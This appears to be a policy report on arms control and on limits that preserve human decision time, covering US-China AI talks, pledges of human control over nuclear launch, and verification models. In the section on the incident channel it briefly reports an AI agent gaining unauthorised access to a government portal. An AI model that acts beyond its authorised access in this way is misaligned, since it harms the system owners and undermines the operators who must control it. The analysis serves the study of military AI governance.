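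The two leaders signed no text and set up no way to check that the other was keeping the promise. The promise also leaves the president with the same twelve minutes to decide. Washington and Beijing did little to build on it over the next year and a half, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

### The vote at the United Nations

In late 2025 Mexico put a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command to the UN General Assembly. It asks nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight of command systems that use AI, and to publish national policies that commit them to this. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next month. The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it.

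The American vote looks odd beside the 2022 promise, which already covered most of what the resolution asks for. It probably reflects, in part, a general dislike of international rules on AI. An American official had told the Security Council that September that Washington rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. A nuclear state could also object to the resolution's premise that AI in command systems is a source of danger. Better software might prevent a false alarm, and a government that hopes for this will not want a text that treats the software mainly as a risk.

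The resolution covers more of the command system than the Lima statement does, but both constrain how states use AI, and neither mentions how much time anyone should have to decide.

### The September 2026 summit

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open talks on AI. The talks began in September as part of a round of trade negotiations in New York between Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. Officials had met to discuss AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

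Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. The American one is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), whose eight points also cover tariffs and the lease of two giant pandas. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two passages on AI side by side. They are close to identical, with a few differences:

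| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

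President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Specialists normally use the term for systems far more capable than people, so an outsider might think the American text covered only those. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text never uses it.

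A more important difference concerns human control. China's separate account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, states that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse. Foreign minister Wang Yi later presented the second idea as something the leaders had agreed, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). But neither idea appears in China's own list of eight results or in the American passage on the dialogue. Both governments confirmed only a plan to talk and a plan for a channel, so the summit produced no jointly endorsed language on human control beyond the Lima sentence.

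In the last item on the Chinese list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This may matter more in a military crisis than the point on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees these working-level arrangements as an effort to make relations less dependent on the two leaders.

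### What the incident channel could carry

Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI and could not be enforced or verified. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other, rather than as arms control. They could still be useful by that lower standard, but Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

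The channel would probably do little for a president facing a missile warning, for the same reasons that a hotline call would. It could help more in a slower incident. According to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. If a similar agent run by an American company got into a Chinese military network during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officers might take the intrusion for the start of an attack. Investigators can need days to trace an intrusion, so a call within the hour could spare both governments days of dangerous uncertainty.

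China would have to believe the caller, and a spy agency that had been caught could falsely claim that its AI had acted on its own. The caller could be more credible by giving details that China could check, such as which machines the agent had reached and how to shut it out. That would reveal something about the agent, and perhaps about how much American officials know of Chinese networks. The officials who negotiated the channel come from the treasury and the trade side of government, which makes them a more sensible choice for an accident at a company than for one involving a drone over the Taiwan Strait.

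### The November round

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. By early December, neither government appears to have announced a meeting or published a result. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue but were still setting up the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination against the security risks of AI and repeated that it must stay under human control. It also reports that Trump named super intelligence as an area for closer cooperation, along with farm products and energy. It does not mention a new round of the dialogue or the channel. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that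 might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Officials may have met privately, as trade negotiators often do. But if a round had produced results, the two presidents would probably have mentioned it eleven days before the end of the month they had set for it. Unless either government reports otherwise, the AI dialogue has held one known session, as part of a trade negotiation, and has no published results on military AI.

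### Appeals from Chicago and Rome

The best-known appeals from outside government have come from Nobel laureates. A group of them met nuclear specialists at the University of Chicago in July 2025, eighty years after the first nuclear test. Their declaration asked nuclear states to maintain the moratorium on test explosions, and the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. On AI, it called for stronger human control and oversight of nuclear command. This would constrain AI in much the same way as the UN resolution, but would not add decision time.

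The Rome declaration of 2026 dealt specifically with AI and nuclear weapons. Its signatories could give it prestige but could not set procedures. The European Leadership Network tried to supply some in the commentary that proposed notice of exercises with autonomous systems. The commentary's suggestions would all improve communication, but none would give a leader more time to decide once an attack looked real.

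### American and Chinese experts

In *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026, an American and a Chinese author discuss steps their countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, has run unofficial talks on the subject with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019. People at such talks can try out ideas that officials would be afraid to put in writing, and later tell their governments which ones the other side did not dismiss.

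Rules on acceptable uses constrain the AI, but they could still preserve decision time if they banned a use that speeds up a fight, such as software that passes a target straight to a weapon without an officer's review. In a peacetime encounter, an officer might take thirty seconds to notice that the target was a fishing boat. The rival would have no good way to check compliance, however, because a software update could remove the review.

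### An incidents agreement for machines

Michael Horowitz wants states to agree on rules for encounters between AI-enabled systems. In 2021, he and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and Horowitz argued for one again in 2026. Of the proposals listed here, this one seems most likely to slow military tempo, but how much depends on details that nobody has negotiated.

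The 1972 rules leave safe distances to a captain's judgement, but a drone boat's software needs a set distance or a rule for calculating one. If the American distance is 500 metres and the Chinese one is two kilometres, the Chinese boat may treat an ordinary American approach as a threat. The two navies would have to compare their distances or agree on one, although the US Navy has long resisted fixed distances.

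The time such a rule would buy is easy to calculate:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

Two boats heading for each other at 20 knots each close at about 20 metres a second. If each must react before they are two kilometres apart, their operators have a little over a minute and a half to call one off. Two jet drones approaching each other at 250 metres a second each would close a ten-kilometre gap in 20 seconds, and would need to start 50 kilometres apart to give their operators as much time. These figures only illustrate the scale of the gain. An officer on watch would gain seconds or a couple of minutes, but a president facing a missile attack would gain nothing unless a collision would otherwise have started the crisis.

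Each side could check compliance with such a rule using radar and cameras, as it does now. The rule might be harder to keep, because a navy that loses a cheap drone loses no sailors and so has less to fear from retaliation. A single accident would also be less serious, because the drone has no crew who could die.

China has long objected to rules that make American patrols off its coast safer. That objection applies more strongly to rules for drones, because drones would let the United States patrol there more often and more cheaply. An agreement on drones might be more likely in places where both sides already fly them and neither expects to keep the other out.

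### A minimum time for review

A more direct proposal would require a person to spend a minimum time considering a machine's recommendation before acting on it. No government is publicly known to have adopted such a rule for nuclear decisions. It is the only proposal that sets a numerical standard for human control, and it would address the weakness in the Lima statement, which treats a ninety-second approval the same as an hour's thought.

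The rule works most simply in targeting. If *n* officers each spend *m* minutes on a target, the most they can approve is

$$\text{targets per hour} = \frac{60n}{m}$$

An officer who spends twenty seconds on each target, as one reportedly did in Gaza, can approve 180 an hour. A ten-minute minimum would reduce that to six. An army could still attack at its old pace if it had thirty times as many officers approving targets, and it might well find them. Each target would then get at least ten minutes of an officer's time, though the rule could not ensure that the officer spent it examining the target.

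A minimum approval time would soon need exceptions. A ship's defences have seconds to stop a missile, so no minimum could apply to them. A truck that fires a rocket and drives away five minutes later would be safe from any weapon that needed ten minutes' approval, and an enemy who knew the rule would train crews to leave before the ten minutes were up. Commanders would ask for an exemption for such targets, and then for similar ones. A rule limited to fixed targets, such as buildings, would be easier to justify because a building will still be there in ten minutes, though the people the attacker wants to hit may have left.

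For nuclear launch, a minimum decision time could prevent a president from retaliating before the first warheads land. A rule might require ten minutes with the assessment before a president could order retaliation. In the example of a missile fired from Russia, twelve minutes are available, so the rule would not prevent a launch in time. In the example of a missile fired from a submarine near the coast, only six are available. A president who obeyed the rule could not launch the silo missiles before the first warheads landed and would have to ride out the attack.

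A minimum review time therefore only reserves part of the time already available for a decision, and where that time is too short, the rule amounts to giving up launch on warning. It would work well alongside a limit that added time. If submarines stayed 7,400 kilometres away, a missile on a normal path would take about 29 minutes to arrive. Assessment would take four minutes and launch five, leaving the president about twenty. A government could then adopt the ten-minute rule without changing its war plans.

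A rival could not verify compliance with the rule, because only the state's own logs would record how long its officers had taken to decide, and no government would hand those over. As with a promise to ride out an attack, a state might adopt the rule because it worries about acting too hastily, but it could not trade the rule for concessions from a rival.

### Minutes added

The table sorts the agreements and proposals by what they do and gives the time each would add between a missile warning and the last moment to respond.

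| Item | What it does | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | Constrains the AI at the final decision | None |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Constrains the AI in command systems | None |
| US-China AI dialogue, 2026 | Improves communication | None |
| AI incident channel, agreed in 2026 | Improves communication | None, though a call might prevent an alarm |
| Chicago declaration's call for human control | Constrains the AI | None |
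| European Leadership Network's proposals after Rome | Improve communication | None |
| Rules on acceptable uses, as Brookings discusses | Constrain the AI | None |
| Incidents agreement for AI-enabled systems | Slows encounters, if it fixes distances | None, but up to a minute or two for crews and operators |
| Minimum review time | Slows the use of the AI's advice | None, but protects the minutes available |

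### Do the promises cost anything?

One objection to promises of human control is that they forbid something no leader would do. This objection follows from AI Frontiers' argument about leaders. If it is right, Biden and Xi gave up nothing by making such a promise in Lima, and more signatories would change nothing either.

Perry World House, an international affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes in a November 2026 paper that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. If the promise had no drawbacks for them, one would expect them to have made it formally by now. A formal text would need to define human control, and the definition might rule out systems or practices that states want to keep. Russia would have to decide whether Perimeter complied, and the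 United States would have to decide how much of its warning system could run on software.

The promise may also help discourage the less obvious kind of delegation that Schwartz and Horowitz described, where a state automates its threat to frighten a rival. A ruler who had publicly promised to keep control would find that threat more awkward to make. He could still make it, though, and a ruler prepared to invade a neighbour would not worry much about breaking a promise. The pledges have a small value and require little of the states that sign them, so they are worth signing but not enough on their own.

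The opposite objection is that governments should not trade away the advantage of speed. Lonergan quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and describes both countries as wanting AI for faster intelligence, targeting and command while fearing how it might affect a crisis. The objection is strong for fights between drones, where reacting first matters so much and neither side can tell beforehand whether the other's machines will wait for approval.

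The argument for speed is weaker for the decisions of a national leader. A president with submarines at sea loses little by taking another hour, and a faster recommendation doesn't help if it is wrong. The argument also tends to conflate how fast a force can find out what is happening with how fast it must act. A government can want information as quickly as possible and still agree to limit how fast it acts. So far, nobody has asked a government to agree to such a limit, and the statements on AI that governments have accepted have not required them to slow any missile, ship or drone.

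### Easier ground?

Perry World House thinks governments may find it easier to agree about AI in nuclear weapons than about AI or nuclear weapons alone. It is pessimistic about ordinary arms control because New START has expired, the conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, and the old two-superpower model does not suit three large nuclear powers. Concern about AI, by contrast, is producing meetings and statements, and the institute hopes that nuclear risk reduction can "piggyback" on this momentum.

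AI poses its own difficulties for negotiators because the technology changes quickly, states want to keep their options open while they learn what it can do, and private companies build most of it. According to the paper, these obstacles are real but "frequently overstated", and the pace that matters for an agreement is the one at which armed forces absorb AI into their training, doctrine and routines. That pace is slow, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. The role of companies also helps, because some of the standards and testing methods for commercial AI are already public and negotiators can refer to them without exposing a secret programme.

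The point about slow absorption is convincing for nuclear command, where a government may keep the same equipment for decades, but less convincing for drones. In Ukraine both armies have changed their drones' software within weeks to get around jamming, so an agreement that described how those drones behave would quickly go out of date.

Some evidence suggests that China is easier to engage on AI and nuclear weapons than on nuclear arms control. Beijing agreed to the Lima statement while refusing to discuss arms control, where its much smaller arsenal gives it a reason to avoid limits and inspections. In talks on AI it can take part as one of two leading powers, and Perry World House wants proposals that Beijing could accept in that role. But the vote at the United Nations points the other way. The United States and Russia opposed a resolution on AI and nuclear weapons even though it did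 not call for inspections. Agreement on this subject may be easier between two leaders who want something to announce than in an assembly trying to bind them.

An agreement on AI in nuclear command could also cover more than who makes the decision. The paper argues that military AI has its effects more through organisations than through any particular model. If so, the useful subject for talks is what officers do with a machine's output: how they check a warning, whom they call, and how much time they practise taking before they decide. American and Chinese officers could describe these routines to each other without revealing any code. Each side would have to take the other's description on trust, but a Chinese general who was told that American crews practise waiting for a second sensor would have information that neither the Lima statement nor the September summit provided.

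## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Only three of the eight cases slowed rival armed forces: the 1991 stand-down, the INF Treaty and the European rules for armies.

| Case | What it slowed | By how much | Adoption | Checking | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up launch on warning | The order to fire silo missiles | Hours or days, if a president waited | American presidents kept the option | Impossible from outside | Never began | – |
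| 1991 stand-down | Bombers and tactical weapons | A few days for American bombers | Matching announcements | Satellites for bombers, nothing for warheads | Bombers: 35 years so far; tactical weapons: about 32 | Bombers: still in force; tactical weapons: Russia's announced deliveries to Belarus |
| Taking missiles off alert | Silo and submarine missiles | A day to several months | Never, for missiles due to stay in service | Mostly inspectors | Never began | – |
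| INF Treaty | Land-based missiles, by moving launch points back | Up to 20 minutes for Moscow | Treaty | Inspectors until 2001, then satellites and other intelligence | 31 years | A Russian violation, Chinese missiles and American withdrawal |
| European notice rules and ceilings | Armies | Days to weeks | A treaty and political promises | Inspectors, overflights and data exchanges | Russia applied the ceilings until 2007 and the notice rules until 2022 | Disputes over Russian troops abroad, then war in Ukraine |
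| Hotlines, launch notices and incident rules | Nothing directly | No extra minutes, but fewer alarms | Agreements, mostly between two states | Satellites, radar and cameras | Up to 63 years so far | Most are still in force |
| Trading pauses | Stock and futures trading | From 350 microseconds to the rest of the day | Exchanges and regulators set them | The exchange's own computers | Since 1988 in the United States, four trading days in China | China dropped its halts after they set off selling |
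| Agreements on AI | Nothing yet | None | Joint statements and a UN resolution | None | Two years so far | Still in force, but no crisis has tested them |

### What states were willing to give up

Most of the limits covered weapons that their owners no longer needed much. By 1991 American nuclear shells in West Germany had no sensible target, and Britain's hidden submarine loses little by taking days to fire. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* covers a much longer period and similarly concludes that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Most states have given up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which cause more suffering but are far more useful to them.

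Gas does have military uses, however. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the longer report behind that article, points out that the threat of gas alone makes enemy troops fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim. States refrain from using gas partly because an enemy could use it against them in return. So a state may give up a useful weapon if it fears its rival using the same one.

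The INF Treaty is the hardest case to explain by a loss of interest in the weapons, because the SS-20 and the Pershing II were both modern missiles. But each side could still reach the same targets with other missiles, and American submarines could hit Moscow about as quickly as the Pershing II. These substitutes made the missiles easier to give up, but they also reduced how much warning time Soviet leaders gained from the treaty.

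A government also compares its sacrifice with its rival's. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three distinct reasons for negotiating. Policymakers have usually pursued more than one at a time. The INF Treaty gave Moscow some extra minutes of warning but required it to destroy a thousand more missiles than Washington. Nobody has found a similar bargain for silo missiles, whose speed American planners value for its own sake. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will ever limit what they consider critical to their goals, and none of the eight cases clearly proves it wrong.

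Timing also mattered. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes its rival less sure what to expect. In September 1987, for example, Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to keep a deal, while Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

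It may seem odd that doubt should help, but a little arithmetic shows why. Let *u* be the chance that the rival will cheat, *m* the chance that monitoring catches it in time, *G* the gain from a deal that both sides keep, and *L* the loss from cheating that nobody catches. If cheating caught in time costs nothing, a deal is worth trying when

$$(1-u)G > u(1-m)L$$

Suppose a government would lose twice as much from undetected cheating as it would gain if both sides complied. If it is 90% sure its rival will cheat, it needs monitoring that catches more than 94% of violations. If political change lowers that estimate to 60%, monitoring needs to catch only about 67%. Inspectors can then offer enough protection, even though the government still expects cheating.

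This fits 1987 and 1991 well, but it does not fit the hotline, which followed the Cuban missile crisis without a change of leadership. An analysis in War on the Rocks also finds that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. In these eight cases, the agreements rivals reached in tense periods mostly set up ways to communicate, which did not require either side to give up weapons.

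### Detection, response and breakout

To protect a state, a limit has to leave it time to respond to a breach as well as to notice it:

$$\text{detection time} + \text{response time} < \text{breakout time}$$

Paul Nitze set much the same standard for the INF Treaty in the 1980s. He wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator the benefit (Ford 2009, *FMCT Verification*). James Baker, secretary of state under the first President Bush, later added that inspectors should be able to spot patterns of small violations. Baker's addition matters for tempo limits because crews could remove safety pins a few at a time during routine maintenance.

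Three invented examples show how much depends on the kind of limit:

| Limit | Detection | Response | Breakout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in storage | 3 days | 10 days | 30 days | Protects, with 17 days to spare |
| Pinned switches | 12 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Fails by 12 hours |
| Software setting | 1 second | 1 minute | 10 seconds | Fails by 51 seconds |

For the stored warheads, suppose the cheater needs thirty days to arm enough missiles for a disarming strike, satellite analysts notice the convoys within three days, and the other side needs ten days to arm some missiles on trucks and hide them. The other side is then ready by day thirteen, well before the cheater can strike. With pinned switches, a rival that responds by pulling its own pins needs as long as the cheater did, so any delay in noticing makes it late. The same would happen with stored warheads if the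 only response were to rearm as many missiles as the cheater. A state therefore needs a quicker response than copying the breach, such as relying on submarines already at sea.

The software example assumes a monitor that reports any change within a second, which is far better than anything in use, and the response still comes too late. Lamberth and Scharre suggest storing the permitted code in chips that nobody can rewrite, so that a cheater would have to replace hardware. Fifty technicians would need nearly 17 hours to change the chips in 5,000 drones, at ten minutes per drone. The limit would then be about as hard to undo as a pinned switch.

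Negotiators can also lengthen breakout time by restricting spare equipment. New START allowed each side 700 deployed launchers and 800 in all, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit on non-deployed launchers was meant to prevent a quick expansion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, has a rule about detection time instead. As quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the rule is that detection time should roughly match the time a state needs to turn stolen material into bomb parts, which leaves little or no time to respond.

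In practice, responding to a violation is often the slowest part. Ifft, in a paper on verification, calls response probably the weakest aspect of inspection systems, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Two Carnegie Endowment analysts (2010) similarly consider enforcement a bigger obstacle to abolishing nuclear weapons than verification. The National Institute for Public Policy blames Washington's habit of overlooking violations to protect the negotiating process. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, but it gave notice of withdrawal only almost five years later. In the example of stored warheads, 17 days of argument would use up the margin.

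Verification can also end before the limit does. Russia stopped New START's inspections and data exchanges but then repeatedly promised to respect the treaty's main limits, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). Without those checks, the United States would probably have taken longer to notice any violation.

### What inspectors learn by looking

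More inspection would seem to be the answer, but it can be dangerous for the host. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyse this problem with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another tries to catch it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the cheat gains from success, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the value of the deal that the cheat stands to lose. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the cheat is better off complying when

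$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \geq \lambda G - k$$

Rivals have to watch a state more closely the faster it can break a limit. When *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, they must be able to catch one attempt in three if a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, and seven in eight if the chance is 20%.

But close monitoring also reveals where the host is weak. Beyond some level of openness, the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the host can reveal enough to reassure the inspecting state without endangering itself, and Coe and Vaynman think that often it can't. Iraq, for example, obstructed inspections in the 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow.

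Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and spies could see the work, so nobody needed inspectors. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain opposed because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen. The INF Treaty succeeded after the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time, because it realised it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access. Negotiators settled for closer checks at fewer places. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that told the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

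Among tempo limits, this problem is mild for bombers on a runway and exercises in a field but severe for submarines, because proving where they are helps an enemy sink them. Blair's paradox about de-alerting adds to the difficulty, because the deepest cuts in readiness are the easiest to see but also make a few hidden weapons matter most. The problem may be worse still for AI. Lonergan notes that China sees AI's security risks partly as risks to the party's own rule, so Beijing might regard inspectors in its military networks much as Saddam regarded them in his palaces.

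In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing beyond whether each side was complying, a deal would be possible even when the cheater could arm quickly and the rival could respond only slowly. The rival would be no worse off than without the deal, and both would have saved money in the meantime. The breakout condition still matters for mutual tempo limits despite this result, because the result assumes that the deal leaves the rival's ability to respond unchanged. A state that has taken its own missiles off alert responds more slowly than it would have without an agreement.

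### How limits ended

The war in Ukraine ended Russia's participation in the Vienna Document and, in practice, the inspections under New START. Ceilings and notice rules restrict the troops a government needs for an invasion, so a government that has decided to invade can hardly comply with them. But the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* points out that arms control was already precarious before the invasion.

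New weapons undermine limits more gradually. The 9M729 broke the INF Treaty, and China's missiles made the treaty less valuable to Washington. India's sealed missile tubes and China's new silos are also weakening the old practice of storing warheads apart from missiles. Lamberth and Scharre trace earlier failures to the same cause. In 1907 governments banned the bombing of undefended cities, without foreseeing how poorly any city could defend itself against aircraft.

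A change of government can end a limit even when no weapon or war has changed the case for it. The joint warning centre in Moscow stalled after such a change, and Congress later reversed the retirement of the navy's nuclear cruise missile. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) warns that polarised politics in democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could obstruct future agreements or stop governments from negotiating them. A limit can also end for more than one reason, as the INF Treaty did.

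Legal form seems to have made little difference. Bush's bomber order was only an announcement, but it has lasted longer than the INF Treaty did. CNAS also finds that legal form matters little over a wider range of cases, and gives the fear of retaliation as the main reason states comply. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

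Accidents can end mutual restraint. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German crews bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. A rule for drones would face the same risk whenever one went off course. But the Incidents at Sea Agreement has survived decades of breaches, probably because the navies had a regular meeting where they could raise complaints.

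### Limits on tempo and limits on AI

In Lamberth and Scharre's account, a limit must be both desirable and feasible to succeed. Desirability depends on how useful a weapon is and how much harm it does. Feasibility depends on whether states can define the limit clearly, comply with it and verify compliance, and on how many of them have to take part. Tempo limits and limits on AI tend to fail to meet different conditions.

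The INF Treaty banned missiles by range, which was easy to understand. A ban on AI would be harder to understand because nobody agrees on where AI begins, and Lamberth and Scharre compare it to banning industrialisation in the nineteenth century. A narrower promise to keep human control over nuclear launch is also unclear, because governments have not defined control. Tempo limits can be badly drafted too. Russia used the exception for snap exercises, much as Germany got around a ban on gas projectiles from before the First World War by releasing gas from canisters at Ypres. According to CNAS, complicated rules have worked best when only two states had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime.

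Tempo limits are generally easier to observe than limits on AI. A weapon that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that does not, so Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating what outsiders can see. States worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous, and set rules for how unmanned ships behave near other vessels. Many of these measures are tempo limits or close to them. Lamberth and Scharre concede that no such rule would cover AI in nuclear command, which a rival cannot observe.

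Limits on software are also the easiest to undo. A limit on the chips that companies use to train large models would be harder to evade, but it would lose its effect as programming becomes more efficient, whereas a limit on missile range would not. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a system that a limit blocks today could be built in three years with a sixteenth of the computing power.

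Tempo limits look better on all three counts. Their weakness is that speed is valuable, and one of the oldest attempts to restrict it failed for that reason. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship, which gave sailors time to escape. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was an easy target even for a lightly armed merchant ship. A rule that made a drone wait for approval in battle would leave it similarly exposed.

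### What sets the clock

AI adds to time pressure in several ways, and a tempo limit can help only where it acts on whatever is causing the hurry.

| Pressure | What sets the clock | What a limit could slow or move | Earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile attack on a capital | Flight time | Launch points | INF Treaty |
| AI searches for hidden missiles | Whether the missiles would survive | The drones, aircraft and ships that carry sensors | INF Treaty, for bunkers only |
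| Cyber operations | How fast software acts, and how long command networks keep working | Nothing between attacker and target | None |
| Missile defence at sea | The last seconds of flight | The incoming missile | None |
| Drone combat | Which machine reacts first | The machines' approach, before any fighting | Incidents at Sea Agreement, for crewed ships and aircraft |

AI might help an attacker find truck-mounted missiles, but a sensor still has to get close enough to see them. Rivals could agree to keep reconnaissance drones away from certain areas, and the country being overflown would detect many violations itself. Satellites would be much harder to exclude. The INF Treaty protected vulnerable targets by removing a missile that threatened Soviet command bunkers, but no agreement has restricted the use of software to search for targets.

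Cyber operations have no flight path to lengthen. American and Chinese experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals, listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, include putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping consequential cyberattacks under human control and setting up a hotline for incidents. None would slow an intrusion once it had begun. Putting nuclear systems off limits has an advantage over most rules about software because each state can look for breaches in its own network, although it may struggle to prove who was responsible.

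In that warning, the government has only minutes to respond because it fears that its command network will soon stop working. The speed of the attack, which might be over in a second, does not set that limit. A government with a separate backup could wait for hours while its engineers investigated.

Even distance does not give a ship more warning from its own radar when a missile skims the waves. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at five metres when it is about 24 kilometres away, whether it was launched from 100 kilometres or 500. The missile then arrives in 80 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, or 27 seconds at 900. A ban on very fast missiles would add nearly a minute, but navies value those missiles because they leave so little time.

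Drone combat has a physical stage, in which the drones move within reach of each other, and a computational stage, in which each side races to react first. States could slow the physical stage by keeping the drones apart. If trucks carrying drones had to stay 100 kilometres behind a border, they would need two hours to reach it at 50 kilometres an hour. However, inspectors might not recognise the trucks, and the rule would end with the first battle. No rule about distance could slow the computational stage that followed.

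A single crisis can also involve both fast and slow pressures. A drone fight near a missile base might last a few seconds, too short for any rule to slow it. The missiles' readiness and flight times would still determine how long the two leaders had to find out whether the fight was an accident.
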